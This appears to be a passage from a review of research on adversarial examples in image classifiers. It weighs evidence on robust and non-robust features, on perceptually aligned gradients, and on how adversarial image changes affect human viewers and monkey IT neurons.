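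With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the search succeeded 98.6% of the time, but the resulting pictures fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these pictures. On ordinary test pictures, the new network's answers matched the true labels 2.5% of the time and the shifted labels 75.9% of the time. It had learned from what people can see, because the alterations contained no useful features.

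He also built a task that should not involve fragile features. The pictures are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can resist any ℓ∞ change up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when he trained a network until it fitted nearly all of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

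Engstrom and colleagues reply that bugs can exist under their account, but that fixing them would not be enough, because useful fragile features would remain. Nakkiran agrees that both bugs and such features can exist. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that pictures that failed to fool other networks were useless for training them. Their theory predicts this result, because it holds that attacks carry over between networks that have learned similar fragile features.

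Nakkiran's comparison runs weaken a different claim, that networks rely more on fragile features when both kinds are available. With an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, his network scored 23.7% by the true labels and 40.4% by the shifted ones, so it relied on the visible features more often. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the scores were 33.2% and 27.3%, so it relied on the fragile features more often. Which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack and the network.

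Crawford and colleagues use a score to distinguish attacks that alter real features of the data from those that exploit bugs. They train four more networks in the same way as the one under attack, average their outputs, and measure how far the average moves between the original picture and the altered one. They then divide this by the typical distance between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the picture had changed class, so the attack probably altered a real feature, while a score near 0 indicates a bug.

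If we count attacks with scores below 0.1 as bugs, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and only 0.2% at 8/255. Attacks therefore shift from mostly exploiting bugs to mostly exploiting features as the budget grows. In robust networks this shift happens at larger budgets, with bugs making up 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and the method assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn much the same features. But an independent check gave consistent results. After random crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label, while 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one.

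The same study found that a network can become more robust without its features changing much. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to be less sensitive to small changes in its own weights, raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs to 27.8%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter a feature stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. A better robustness score against small perturbations may therefore reflect fewer bugs rather than features closer to those people use.

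### Fragile features inside robust ones

If useful fragile features exist, some might be statistical accidents with no connection to anything people see, and others might be small pieces of larger patterns that people do see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* calls the second case entanglement.

Tsilivis and Kempe displayed individual features of an idealised neural network of infinite width. Such a network predicts a label by comparing a picture with every training picture, using a measure of similarity (the neural tangent kernel) that doesn't change during training. They split this measure into components. Each component is a feature in the formal sense, and together they add up to the network's prediction. When the task was to tell cars from airplanes, many of the first 100 features were useful but not robust, and these "seem random to human observers". The features with the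 most weight tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. One seemed to capture the picture's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges.

This is some of the most direct evidence that some useful features make no sense to people. It also shows that a feature can be robust and easy to name without being one people use, since people probably don't tell a car from an airplane by its dominant colour. But a feature that looks random in isolation may still be one people use, since a piece of a dog's nose might also look random without the rest of the dog.

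The entanglement study therefore tested for overlap by training networks on the two relabelled sets, which should teach them mainly fragile features, and then testing them on robustified pictures, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing. After random relabelling, the CIFAR-10 network scored between 21.4% and 23.4%, depending on the robustness of the network used to make the test pictures. Leakage could explain some of that, so the fixed-rule networks give better evidence of overlap. They scored 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 21.8% to 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11% if the classes are equally common.

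The CIFAR-10 margin is small. The researchers reply that it understates the overlap, because the robust features these networks learned point to the wrong class and lower the score. A more serious problem is that the robustified images may contain stray non-robust features, which would help such a network even without any entanglement. The experiment therefore makes overlap likely, but it does not measure how much of what networks learn overlaps in this way.

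An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that fragile detail doesn't act alone. They took photographs that their robust network classified correctly and their other network didn't, and transferred the finest detail onto photographs that both networks classified correctly. If the detail were misleading in itself, the wrong label should have transferred with it. This happened in only 0.17% of cases. The experiment tested misleading patterns, so it is only indirect evidence about useful fragile features, but it fits the view that how a fine pattern affects a network depends on the larger shapes around it.

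Because of entanglement, non-robust features can also overlap with the features humans use. A non-robust feature that responds to faint traces of whiskers still responds to part of a cat, so it would be a mistake to call all non-robust features incomprehensible. Some may only look incomprehensible because an attack changes the trace without changing the rest of the cat. Other explanations of fragility don't depend on which features are in the data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* examines one of these, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

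### Whether the features belong to the data

All four sets came from networks trained to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* asked in 2023 whether the features would still be useful to networks trained in other ways. Besides ordinary training with labels, the researchers used three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures:

- Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for different crops and recolourings of the same picture.
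- Masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion, which trains it to remove noise.

They trained networks on a robustified set and on a non-robust set like the 2019 control, then fitted a simple classifier on top. They divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original pictures, and used the lowest of the four results as the score. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it was 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features did much better when training used labels, with a score of 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet.

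The other methods have non-robust features of their own. The researchers built a non-robust training set by attacking a contrastive network. A second contrastive network trained on this set reached 60.02% accuracy, while a network trained with labels reached only 18.71%.

The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, rather than real features. That goes too far, because a feature can still correlate with the label when a particular training method fails to learn it. Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that some useful features might be learnable only by certain architectures. The experiment does show that the data alone don't determine which non-robust features a network will use. The paper also reasonably assumes that features people use should be useful under many kinds of training, but green backgrounds are probably useful under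 many kinds of training too.

Robustness carried over even less well than usefulness. The researchers used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than the 2019 team had used, to test networks trained on robustified CIFAR-10 pictures. Networks trained with labels had a robust accuracy of 18.93% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% reported in 2019. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 it was 12.37%, and the worst of the four training methods gave 0.23%. Without the random flips and crops that are routine in training, the 18.93% would have been closer to 8%.

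They took this to mean that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues suggest instead that their network, trained on robustified pictures, went back to using fragile features. Its robust accuracy was 2.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Only 9.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1, whereas most should have scored near 0 if bugs were the cause. As a check, the researchers used this network to build a second robustified set. Its pictures mostly looked like the random ones they had started from, as they do when the source is a standard network.

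Entanglement would explain how this happens. A picture that contains a robust pattern also contains the small fragile pieces that make it up, and standard training can use those pieces. The assumption behind the robustified set, that the procedure changes only the features the robust network uses, therefore seems to be false. So a person could see an obvious frog in a robustified image and still be wrong about what a network trained on such images had learned to recognise.

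## Pictures and gradients taken from robust networks

The idea that robust networks use human features spread mainly through another kind of picture, which researchers compute from a network after training it. The simplest is a plot of the input gradient. A researcher gives the network a picture and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The researcher then uses the chain rule to find, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value alone changed slightly. If the rate is 2, raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. (Training uses the same method to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels.) These rates make up the gradient. There is one for each pixel value, so a computer can display them as a second picture of the same size.

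Tsipras and colleagues displayed networks' gradients for digits and photographs as pictures. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the original images. The researchers did little to improve the pictures; for photographs, they clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest. Earlier researchers had extracted meaningful pictures from the gradients of standard networks, but only with more elaborate techniques.

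Tsipras and colleagues also changed test pictures step by step along the gradient to raise the loss, allowing a far larger total change than in training. With a standard network, the result looked like a noisy version of the original. With a robust network, it often looked like a picture of another class, and blending it with the original in different proportions gave a plausible series of in-between pictures. They called these experiments "only exploratory".

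### Looking inside the network

Engstrom and colleagues then studied the representation, the list of outputs from the network's second-to-last layer. They used three methods to compare standard networks with networks trained against an ℓ2 adversary, mostly on Restricted ImageNet.

The first recovers a picture from its representation, with the same search that Ilyas and colleagues used to make robustified pictures. It looks for the change δ to a starting picture x₁ that minimises

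‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂,

where R(x) is the representation of x and x₂ is the target picture. As in the control set, a standard network usually gave a result that still looked like the starting picture. With a robust network, the result looked like the target, even when the search began from random noise.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited the length of δ. A small change to the picture was enough to bring the standard network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network's came close only when the limit was much larger than the budget used in training. This is good evidence that robust training affects how a network responds to changes well beyond those the adversary could make.

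The method also worked on pictures from classes that the network had never learned. Engstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that the representation captures general features. But a representation with enough information to rebuild a picture of an unfamiliar object probably contains more than the network needs to tell its own classes apart. So recovering a feature from a representation doesn't show that the network uses it to classify.

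Another way to see what a single unit responds to is to start from any picture, or from noise, and change the pixels to make that unit's output as large as possible. Standard networks gave meaningless or abstract patterns. In robust networks, the same recognisable concept appeared whatever the starting picture, and it also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly. Earlier researchers had often needed to add random shifts or a preference for natural-looking images to get readable results, which made it hard to tell what came from the network. Engstrom and colleagues used no such additions, which is the greatest strength of their evidence.

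To add a feature to an existing photograph, they ran the same search but stopped as soon as the chosen unit's output exceeded that of every other unit. This added "stripes" or "red limbs" and left the rest of the photograph recognisable.

### What a recognisable picture can prove

In all these experiments, the researchers judged the pictures by looking at them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that claims about the human alignment of robust networks were "mostly based on visualizations of their internal representations". They knew of no formal validation of these claims and called for extensive experiments on human perception.

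Judging these pictures by eye is risky because it's easier to see a bird in a blur if you know somebody was trying to make one. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, made pictures of this type from several networks. Those from a standard network were unrecognisable, but the researchers could identify some, such as the bird and the boat, once they knew the target class.

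Still, if a unit's picture is full of obvious stripes, the unit almost certainly responds to stripes. That doesn't show that people use the same feature to recognise the class. Helland and VanHoudnos noticed that when they altered pictures to make a robust network classify them as "horse", a rider often appeared on the horse. They offer this only as an anecdote, but the likely cause is that about 20% of the horse pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set include a rider. People can recognise a rider but don't need one to recognise a horse, so a recognisable picture can still be evidence against the identity claim.

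A picture also doesn't show how much the network relies on what appears in it. In the invented cat pictures from earlier, the whiskers cover 50 pixels and are 0.2 brighter than neutral, while a background patch covers 10,000 pixels and is 0.1 brighter. Suppose a network's "cat" score is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.01 on each whisker pixel and 0.001 on each background pixel. The gradient of this score is the list of weights, so the whiskers stand out ten times as strongly as the background. But the whiskers add 50 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the score, and the background adds 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1. The network relies mostly on the background, but a viewer of the gradient would probably conclude the opposite. Clipping the largest values would reduce the contrast, but the viewer would still have to add up the pixels' contributions.

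Pictures of single units are similarly limited, because they show what raises a unit's output but not how much weight the final layer gives that unit or how often it is active on ordinary photographs. To measure how much a network relies on a feature, researchers have to change the feature in real photographs and check whether the network's answer changes.

Finally, a few pictures may not represent the rest. Engstrom and colleagues picked some of their units at random, which guards against showing only the best ones. But that layer of their ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. Even if a quarter of them gave unrecognisable pictures, ten units chosen at random would all give recognisable ones about 6% of the time. Robust networks can respond to images that mean nothing to people. Reznik and colleagues note that when researchers pitted robust networks against one another, the resulting images were often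 unrecognisable.

### Why the gradients look meaningful

If robust networks used the same features as people, that would explain why their gradients look meaningful. But other explanations don't involve people. One is the theorem about two Gaussian clouds, in which robust training turns the gradient towards the line joining the centres of the classes. Others deal with real networks.

Helland and VanHoudnos start from the fact that a small change δ raises the loss by about δ · ∇L, where ∇L is the input gradient. As with the weighted sums of features earlier, the most damage an ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε can do is ε times a sum of absolute values, in this case those of the gradient, written ‖∇L‖₁. So for small budgets, adversarial training approximately minimises

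L + ε‖∇L‖₁.

The L term places the boundary between the classes. The other term makes the network smooth, meaning its output changes slowly around the training pictures. Helland and VanHoudnos argue that together these are enough to produce recognisable pictures. A well-placed boundary makes the gradient point towards real examples of the target class, and smoothness stops a step-by-step search from getting stuck before it reaches them.

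To test this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks in eight ways. Starting from random noise, they changed the pixels over 2,048 steps to make each network choose a given class, without limiting the size of the changes. Networks trained with smoothness penalties that approximate adversarial training produced pictures with recognisable parts, such as tyres, antler-like shapes and a ship's mast. Adversarial training itself produced recognisable objects, including a deer and a truck.

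The researchers trained one of the eight networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that has separate terms for accuracy and stability, and gave the stability term a weight of 10,000. The resulting network was smooth but answered "ship" to every picture. No alteration can change that answer, but the network's gradients are close to zero and meaningless. With an ordinary weight of 6, TRADES produced the most robust of the useful networks, yet that network's pictures seemed less recognisable than those from two less robust ones. This suggests that the most robust network doesn't necessarily produce the most human-looking pictures, though the only evidence is two researchers' impressions of a small set of images. They write "human-recognizability" instead of "interpretability" because it isn't clear to them that such pictures explain how a network makes its decisions.

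Smoothness would also explain why networks can produce recognisable pictures without adversarial training. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found such pictures with classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input.

Another explanation starts from the fact that natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. Mathematicians describe such a set as a manifold, a curved surface inside a much larger space. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always 0 in real pictures. A classifier that computes x₁ + 5x₂ then gives the same answers on real pictures as one that computes x₁, but its gradient is (1, 5), which points mostly in a direction in which real pictures never vary. It is also much easier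 to attack. If the boundary between the classes is at 0, an ℓ2 change of about 0.2 brings the picture (1, 0) to the boundary, compared with 1 for the other classifier.

Training for accuracy alone does nothing to remove the 5. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. This weakens the other half of the comparison made by Tsipras and colleagues. Both classifiers in the example use x₁ and nothing else on real pictures, although one gradient looks like noise and the other doesn't. A noisy gradient is therefore poor evidence that a standard network ignores the edges and shapes people use. (The relabelled training sets are much better evidence that standard networks also use features people don't.)

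Robust training does remove the 5, since this makes attacks harder without reducing accuracy. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proves that, for very small random noise, a network is much less sensitive to changes that leave the manifold than to changes overall if and only if its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. A gradient that lies along the manifold resembles a difference between two natural images, which would explain why people find it meaningful.

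They also prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier highlights only the "signal", the part of a picture that carries information about the label. In their example of cats and dogs, the signal is the animal, because they assume that backgrounds are unrelated to the label. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when there are many varied classes. If frogs usually appear against green, the green is part of the signal, so by their theory the gradient will highlight the background as well as the frog.

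Srinivas and colleagues tested the account on CIFAR-10 by training networks with three methods at increasing strengths. They compared each network's gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would change a picture to make it more typical of real ones. As the networks became more robust, the similarity rose, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. The most robust networks had stopped responding even to changes along the manifold, and their accuracy dropped steeply. The same rise and fall appeared with small ImageNet pictures. These results agree with what Helland and VanHoudnos saw by eye, that gradients look less meaningful once robustness passes some point. However, no people took part in the study, and the similarity score came from another neural network, although that score matches human judgements well in other settings.

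### Training networks to have meaningful gradients

If robustness and meaningful gradients are so closely linked, training for the gradients alone might make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried this without showing the network any altered pictures. For each training picture x and each class c, they chose a target direction g(x, c) in which the picture ought to change to look more like that class. They then added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

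λ Σ [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g(x, c))].

Here f_c is the network's score for class c, the sum runs over all classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point the same way. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so shrinking the gradient doesn't lower the penalty.

Pictures are not labelled with a "correct" gradient, so the experiments used several substitutes as targets. The simplest points from the current picture towards one arbitrary picture of the class. Others point towards the average of the class or towards the picture in the class most similar to the current one. The most elaborate is the difference between the changes a diffusion model produces with and without the class as an input. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18.

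| Training | No attack | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Towards one picture | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the most similar picture | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

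Every version produced substantial robustness. Under a larger ℓ2 budget of 1, the diffusion version reached 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for ℓ2 adversarial training. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training pictures, its accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was 65.96%, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. Raising λ made the networks more robust and their pictures more recognisable.

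This is strong evidence that shaping a network's gradients can make it robust, but it is less clear that the gradients have to match human perception. Most of the gain under ℓ2 attacks comes from a target that moves a dog towards one particular cat photograph, which is not how a person would turn a dog into a cat. Perhaps any target made of broad shapes works, because it steers the network away from fine detail that an adversary could exploit. Ganz and colleagues judged by eye how well the gradients matched human perception, and noted that there was no accepted way to measure it.

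Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got a similar result on full ImageNet without a target direction. They penalised only the size of the gradient, the ‖∇L‖₁ term in the approximation above. Their network correctly classified 77.78% of unaltered photographs, and 51.58% under a strong ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255. Adversarial training gave 77.20% and 56.12%, but needed more computation. The gradient penalty depends on the network having smooth internal functions, and it failed on a common older design whose functions have a sharp corner.

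The penalty applied only to the size of the gradients, but the penalised network's gradients closely resembled the input photographs and looked much like those of adversarially trained networks. So making gradients small can also make them look human-like. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained networks to concentrate their gradients on the edges in each photograph, without penalising size, and this too improved robustness significantly. But a photograph has edges in its background as well as around the object, so a gradient that traces them all will look like the photograph whether the network uses the object, such as a frog, or the background, such as a pond.

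Other work links robustness to explanation without relying on how anything looks. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks so that their attribution maps, which score each part of a picture by how much it contributes to the answer, change little when the picture changes. The scores in their maps add up to the network's score for the class, so an attack that changes the answer must also change the maps, by at least half the original gap between the scores of the original and new classes. Training for stable maps made the networks robust, but even a perfectly stable map can highlight something irrelevant, such as a ruler next to a tumour.

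### Comparing the maps with people's own

A better test is to compare such maps with data from people. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, using ClickMe, a dataset in which people clicked on the parts of a photograph they found useful for recognising the object. They trained 11 versions of one architecture, each with a different balance between learning to classify pictures and learning what pictures typically look like. They then measured how closely each network's attribution maps agreed with the human ones.

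The best match came from a network trained with about 30% of the weight on learning what pictures look like. Networks trained for only one of the two goals did worse. The experiment varied only this balance and used no adversarial training, so a network's maps can be brought closer to people's without it. We can't tell from this result how adversarially trained networks would compare.

Even a close match would show only that a network and a person depend on the same place in the picture. Both might depend on a cat's head, the person because of the shape of the ears and the network because of the texture of the fur. The best balance also varied with the test. The network that best matched how often people disagree about an ambiguous picture, for instance, was trained with about 80% of the weight on learning what pictures look like, so it was not the network whose maps were most like people's.

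## Whether image changes that sway robust networks also sway people and brains

Researchers who compute pictures from a robust network know what those pictures should show, so their impressions are weak evidence. A stricter test is to alter a photograph until a network classifies it differently, then ask people who don't know about the alteration what they see. If people also switch to the new class, the alteration must contain something that indicates that class to both people and the network. These experiments provide the strongest evidence that robust features overlap with the features people use.

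### Alterations that change people's answers

The most thorough of these experiments is in Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then clicked one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. A few trials showed a blue circle or triangle instead. The researchers used errors on these trials to estimate how often each person clicked at random, and corrected the results for it.

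The researchers designed the alterations with four versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. One was standard, and the others were robust networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They were most interested in alterations with an ℓ2 length of up to 30, because random noise of that length leaves people's answers unchanged. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by a length of about 130. Spread evenly over a picture, an alteration of length 30 changes each pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255.

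In one experiment, the alteration only had to drive the network away from the correct label. The standard network's alterations did almost nothing to people. When the budget-3 network's alterations had length 30, about 90% of people's answers named a different class from the original. The budget-1 network's alterations affected people less, as did the budget-10 network's at that length. This fits the earlier finding that gradients look most natural at an intermediate level of robustness. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

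In the other experiment, the alteration had to produce a particular class. At length 30, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. As a control, the researchers blended each photograph with a real picture of the target class, within the same limit. This didn't raise the rate at all, so the robust network's changes were much more efficient than adding a faint copy of a real picture. People also chose the target class for pictures that the network had not trained on, 51% of the time for new photographs of the same nine classes and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media.

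Starting from random noise gave the highest rate, 70%, even though the researchers say the pictures were often unconvincing for some classes. People had to pick one of nine labels, and a vague resemblance to a crab may be enough for someone to choose "crab" when the other eight labels fit even worse. The percentages therefore measure which class a picture suggests most, and people may not have felt they were looking at a crab.

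### How much overlap this implies

A network trained with a budget of 3 is unaffected by most alterations of that length. An alteration ten times as long succeeds mainly by changing features that are robust at that budget. People respond to these alterations too, so they can almost certainly use some of the network's robust features to tell the classes apart.

An image change that sways both a network and people doesn't show that they use all the same features. If a network recognises frogs by both their eyes and green surroundings, changing an image to make the network answer "frog" will add both, and someone who goes by the eyes alone will still answer "frog". To find features that only the network uses, researchers would have to add each feature separately.

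A change of length 30 is large enough to add parts of an animal to a picture, since Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of length 19. Someone who then answers "cat" may be describing the picture correctly. The results therefore seem to be better evidence of how well a robust network has learned what cats look like than of the "bugs" in human vision that Gaziv and colleagues describe. They are still informative, because the standard network was allowed changes of the same length and produced nothing that people took for another animal.

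Alterations had to be about twice as large, measured by vector length, to disrupt people as often as a robust network. The comparison was with a second network, trained in the same way from different starting weights, because nobody can compute an attack directly on a person. In a simplified model, the network and the person each add up weighted pixel values, their two lists of weights have the same overall length, and each changes answer when the sum rises by the same amount. The network's most efficient alteration points along its own weights and raises the person's sum by only cos θ times as much, where θ is the angle between the two lists. A twofold gap would then mean that cos θ is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees, so the two lists would overlap only partly.

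Two random lists of 150,528 weights, with one weight for each value in these pictures, would typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.5 is far more agreement than chance would produce, but still far from identity. Human vision is not a weighted sum, though, and the gap might instead mean that people use the same features but are half as sensitive to them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

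The result may also depend on the perturbation set. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen class. Reznik and colleagues tested only ℓ∞-trained networks and got results much less favourable to robust networks, so the choice of budget could explain part of the disagreement.

### Alterations designed on standard networks

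If people used only robust features, we might expect image changes designed to fool standard networks to have no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made the task hard by showing 38 participants each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed each change to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network an added layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture as the eye does. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice the changes on the screen.

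As their main control, the researchers flipped the alteration upside down before adding it. Flipping keeps the alteration's strength and texture but breaks its match with the picture, so image degradation alone can't explain any extra errors caused by the unflipped version. They also removed pictures with obvious colour cues, such as pet photographs with large green lawns, because nearly all of these showed dogs.

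People made more errors with the unflipped alterations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) give figures for an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped alterations (95% confidence interval), with an effect size of d = 0.66. Cohen's d divides a difference by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. But when other participants had unlimited time to look at the cats and dogs, the error rates were still 13.5% and 8.9%. The researchers accept that some of the effect may come from alterations hiding important parts of the animal.

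They therefore ran three more experiments with much smaller changes and unlimited viewing time. Each participant saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants couldn't choose between them by recognizing the object. About 390 people took part in each experiment, and the ℓ∞ budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255.

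| The two versions of, say, an omelette or a cat | Choices that agreed with the networks, all budgets (95% interval) | Effect size d at a budget of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 53–55% | 0.18 |
| An omelette made more cat-like, and the same omelette with that alteration flipped left to right | 55–57% | 0.20 |
| An omelette made more cat-like, and the same omelette made more truck-like | 55–57% | 0.18 |

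The last comparison is the most convincing, because participants gave different answers about the same pair depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. A general preference for the sharper or messier picture wouldn't produce that. But the effect is tiny. With a budget of 2/255, people agreed with the networks 52% of the time in this experiment, while a network not used to design the alterations agreed 85.3% of the time. If participants' scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.18 means only about 57% of them leaned in the predicted direction.

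These results are compatible with the lack of any effect from the standard network in the nine-class experiment. The original animal was plainly visible in that experiment and was one of the available answers, so a slight hint of something else would rarely change anyone's choice. The image changes were also made with only one standard network, and Nakkiran's experiments showed that an attack on one network can exploit quirks that no other network shares. An attack that has to fool many networks at once relies less on such quirks and more on patterns in the data that people might also be sensitive to.

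So people aren't blind to the alterations that fool standard networks. It is harder to say whether they use non-robust features, because a small alteration also changes robust features slightly, as it did in the randomly relabelled training sets. If one version of an image is slightly bluer, for example, a careful viewer could pick it as more like an airplane, although people don't need blueness to recognise one. In terms of the three meanings of "human", comparing two versions tests whether people associate a feature with a class, but doesn't show that they use it to classify images.

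Edges are another candidate. Veerabadran and colleagues compared alterations from two types of network with similar accuracy: convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, and self-attention networks, which can compare distant parts directly. People chose the self-attention version as more like the target class about 61% of the time (d = 0.91). Those alterations had more edges, often along existing outlines, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges. The correlation was weak (0.16), but it suggests that people respond partly to slightly redrawn shapes, which are visible and probably not all fragile.

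Researchers had earlier disputed whether people and networks agree on adversarial images at all. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess which labels networks had given to a wide variety of these images, including patterns resembling television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. Their criticism is a good reason to trust effects that depend on the question asked, and to be wary of high agreement when people choose from a short list of labels.

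### Judgements of similarity

People can also judge how alike two pictures look without naming anything. Researchers can measure similarity in a network by comparing its internal representations of the two pictures, then check whether this measure ranks pairs as people do. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to CLIP, a network that learns by matching pictures with captions, and reported that adversarially robust versions can give better measures of perceived similarity. Reznik and colleagues cite this as evidence that robust training can bring networks closer to human vision.

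We can learn little about individual features from a match of this kind, because a similarity score combines them all. Two photographs of frogs in ponds share both frogs and ponds, so a network that responds mostly to ponds could still rank them as closer to each other than to a photograph of a truck in a street.

### How sensitive single neurons are

Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison between a network's features and those of a visual system, at least in monkeys. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much small image changes could alter the activity of neurons at 21 recording sites there.

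An attack on a network uses its gradient, which nobody can compute for a brain. The researchers instead built a stand-in from a robust ResNet-50, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2, and an extra layer that converted its features into predicted neural responses. They attacked the stand-in, showed the altered pictures to a monkey, refitted the stand-in to the monkey's responses and repeated this over six days. For alterations of length 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

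To compare neurons with network units, the researchers divided the largest change in response they could cause by how much the response normally varies between photographs. By this measure, the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust networks trained with a budget of 3. The true gap between the IT sites and the robust networks must be at least as large, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect stand-in for its neurons.

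An alteration of length 1 is smaller than turning a single black pixel white, which has a length of 1.73. In a separate test, 50 people judged whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical, and they detected alterations of length 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Yet alterations of this size measurably changed the monkey's neural responses. Alterations with an average length of 4 could make a site respond to pictures from its least preferred class as strongly as it normally did to its favourite class. At length 10, sites fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for their favourite classes, though the altered pictures usually didn't look like members of those classes.

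This complicates the idea that people rely only on robust features. Under the formal definition, a neuron's response is a feature. If an image change of length 4 can make a neuron that prefers one class respond just as strongly to another, its response may well be a non-robust feature for changes up to that length, even though the neuron belongs to a visual system that recognises objects reliably. Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, and suggest that either primate vision is less robust than it seems or the brain corrects such errors at a later stage.

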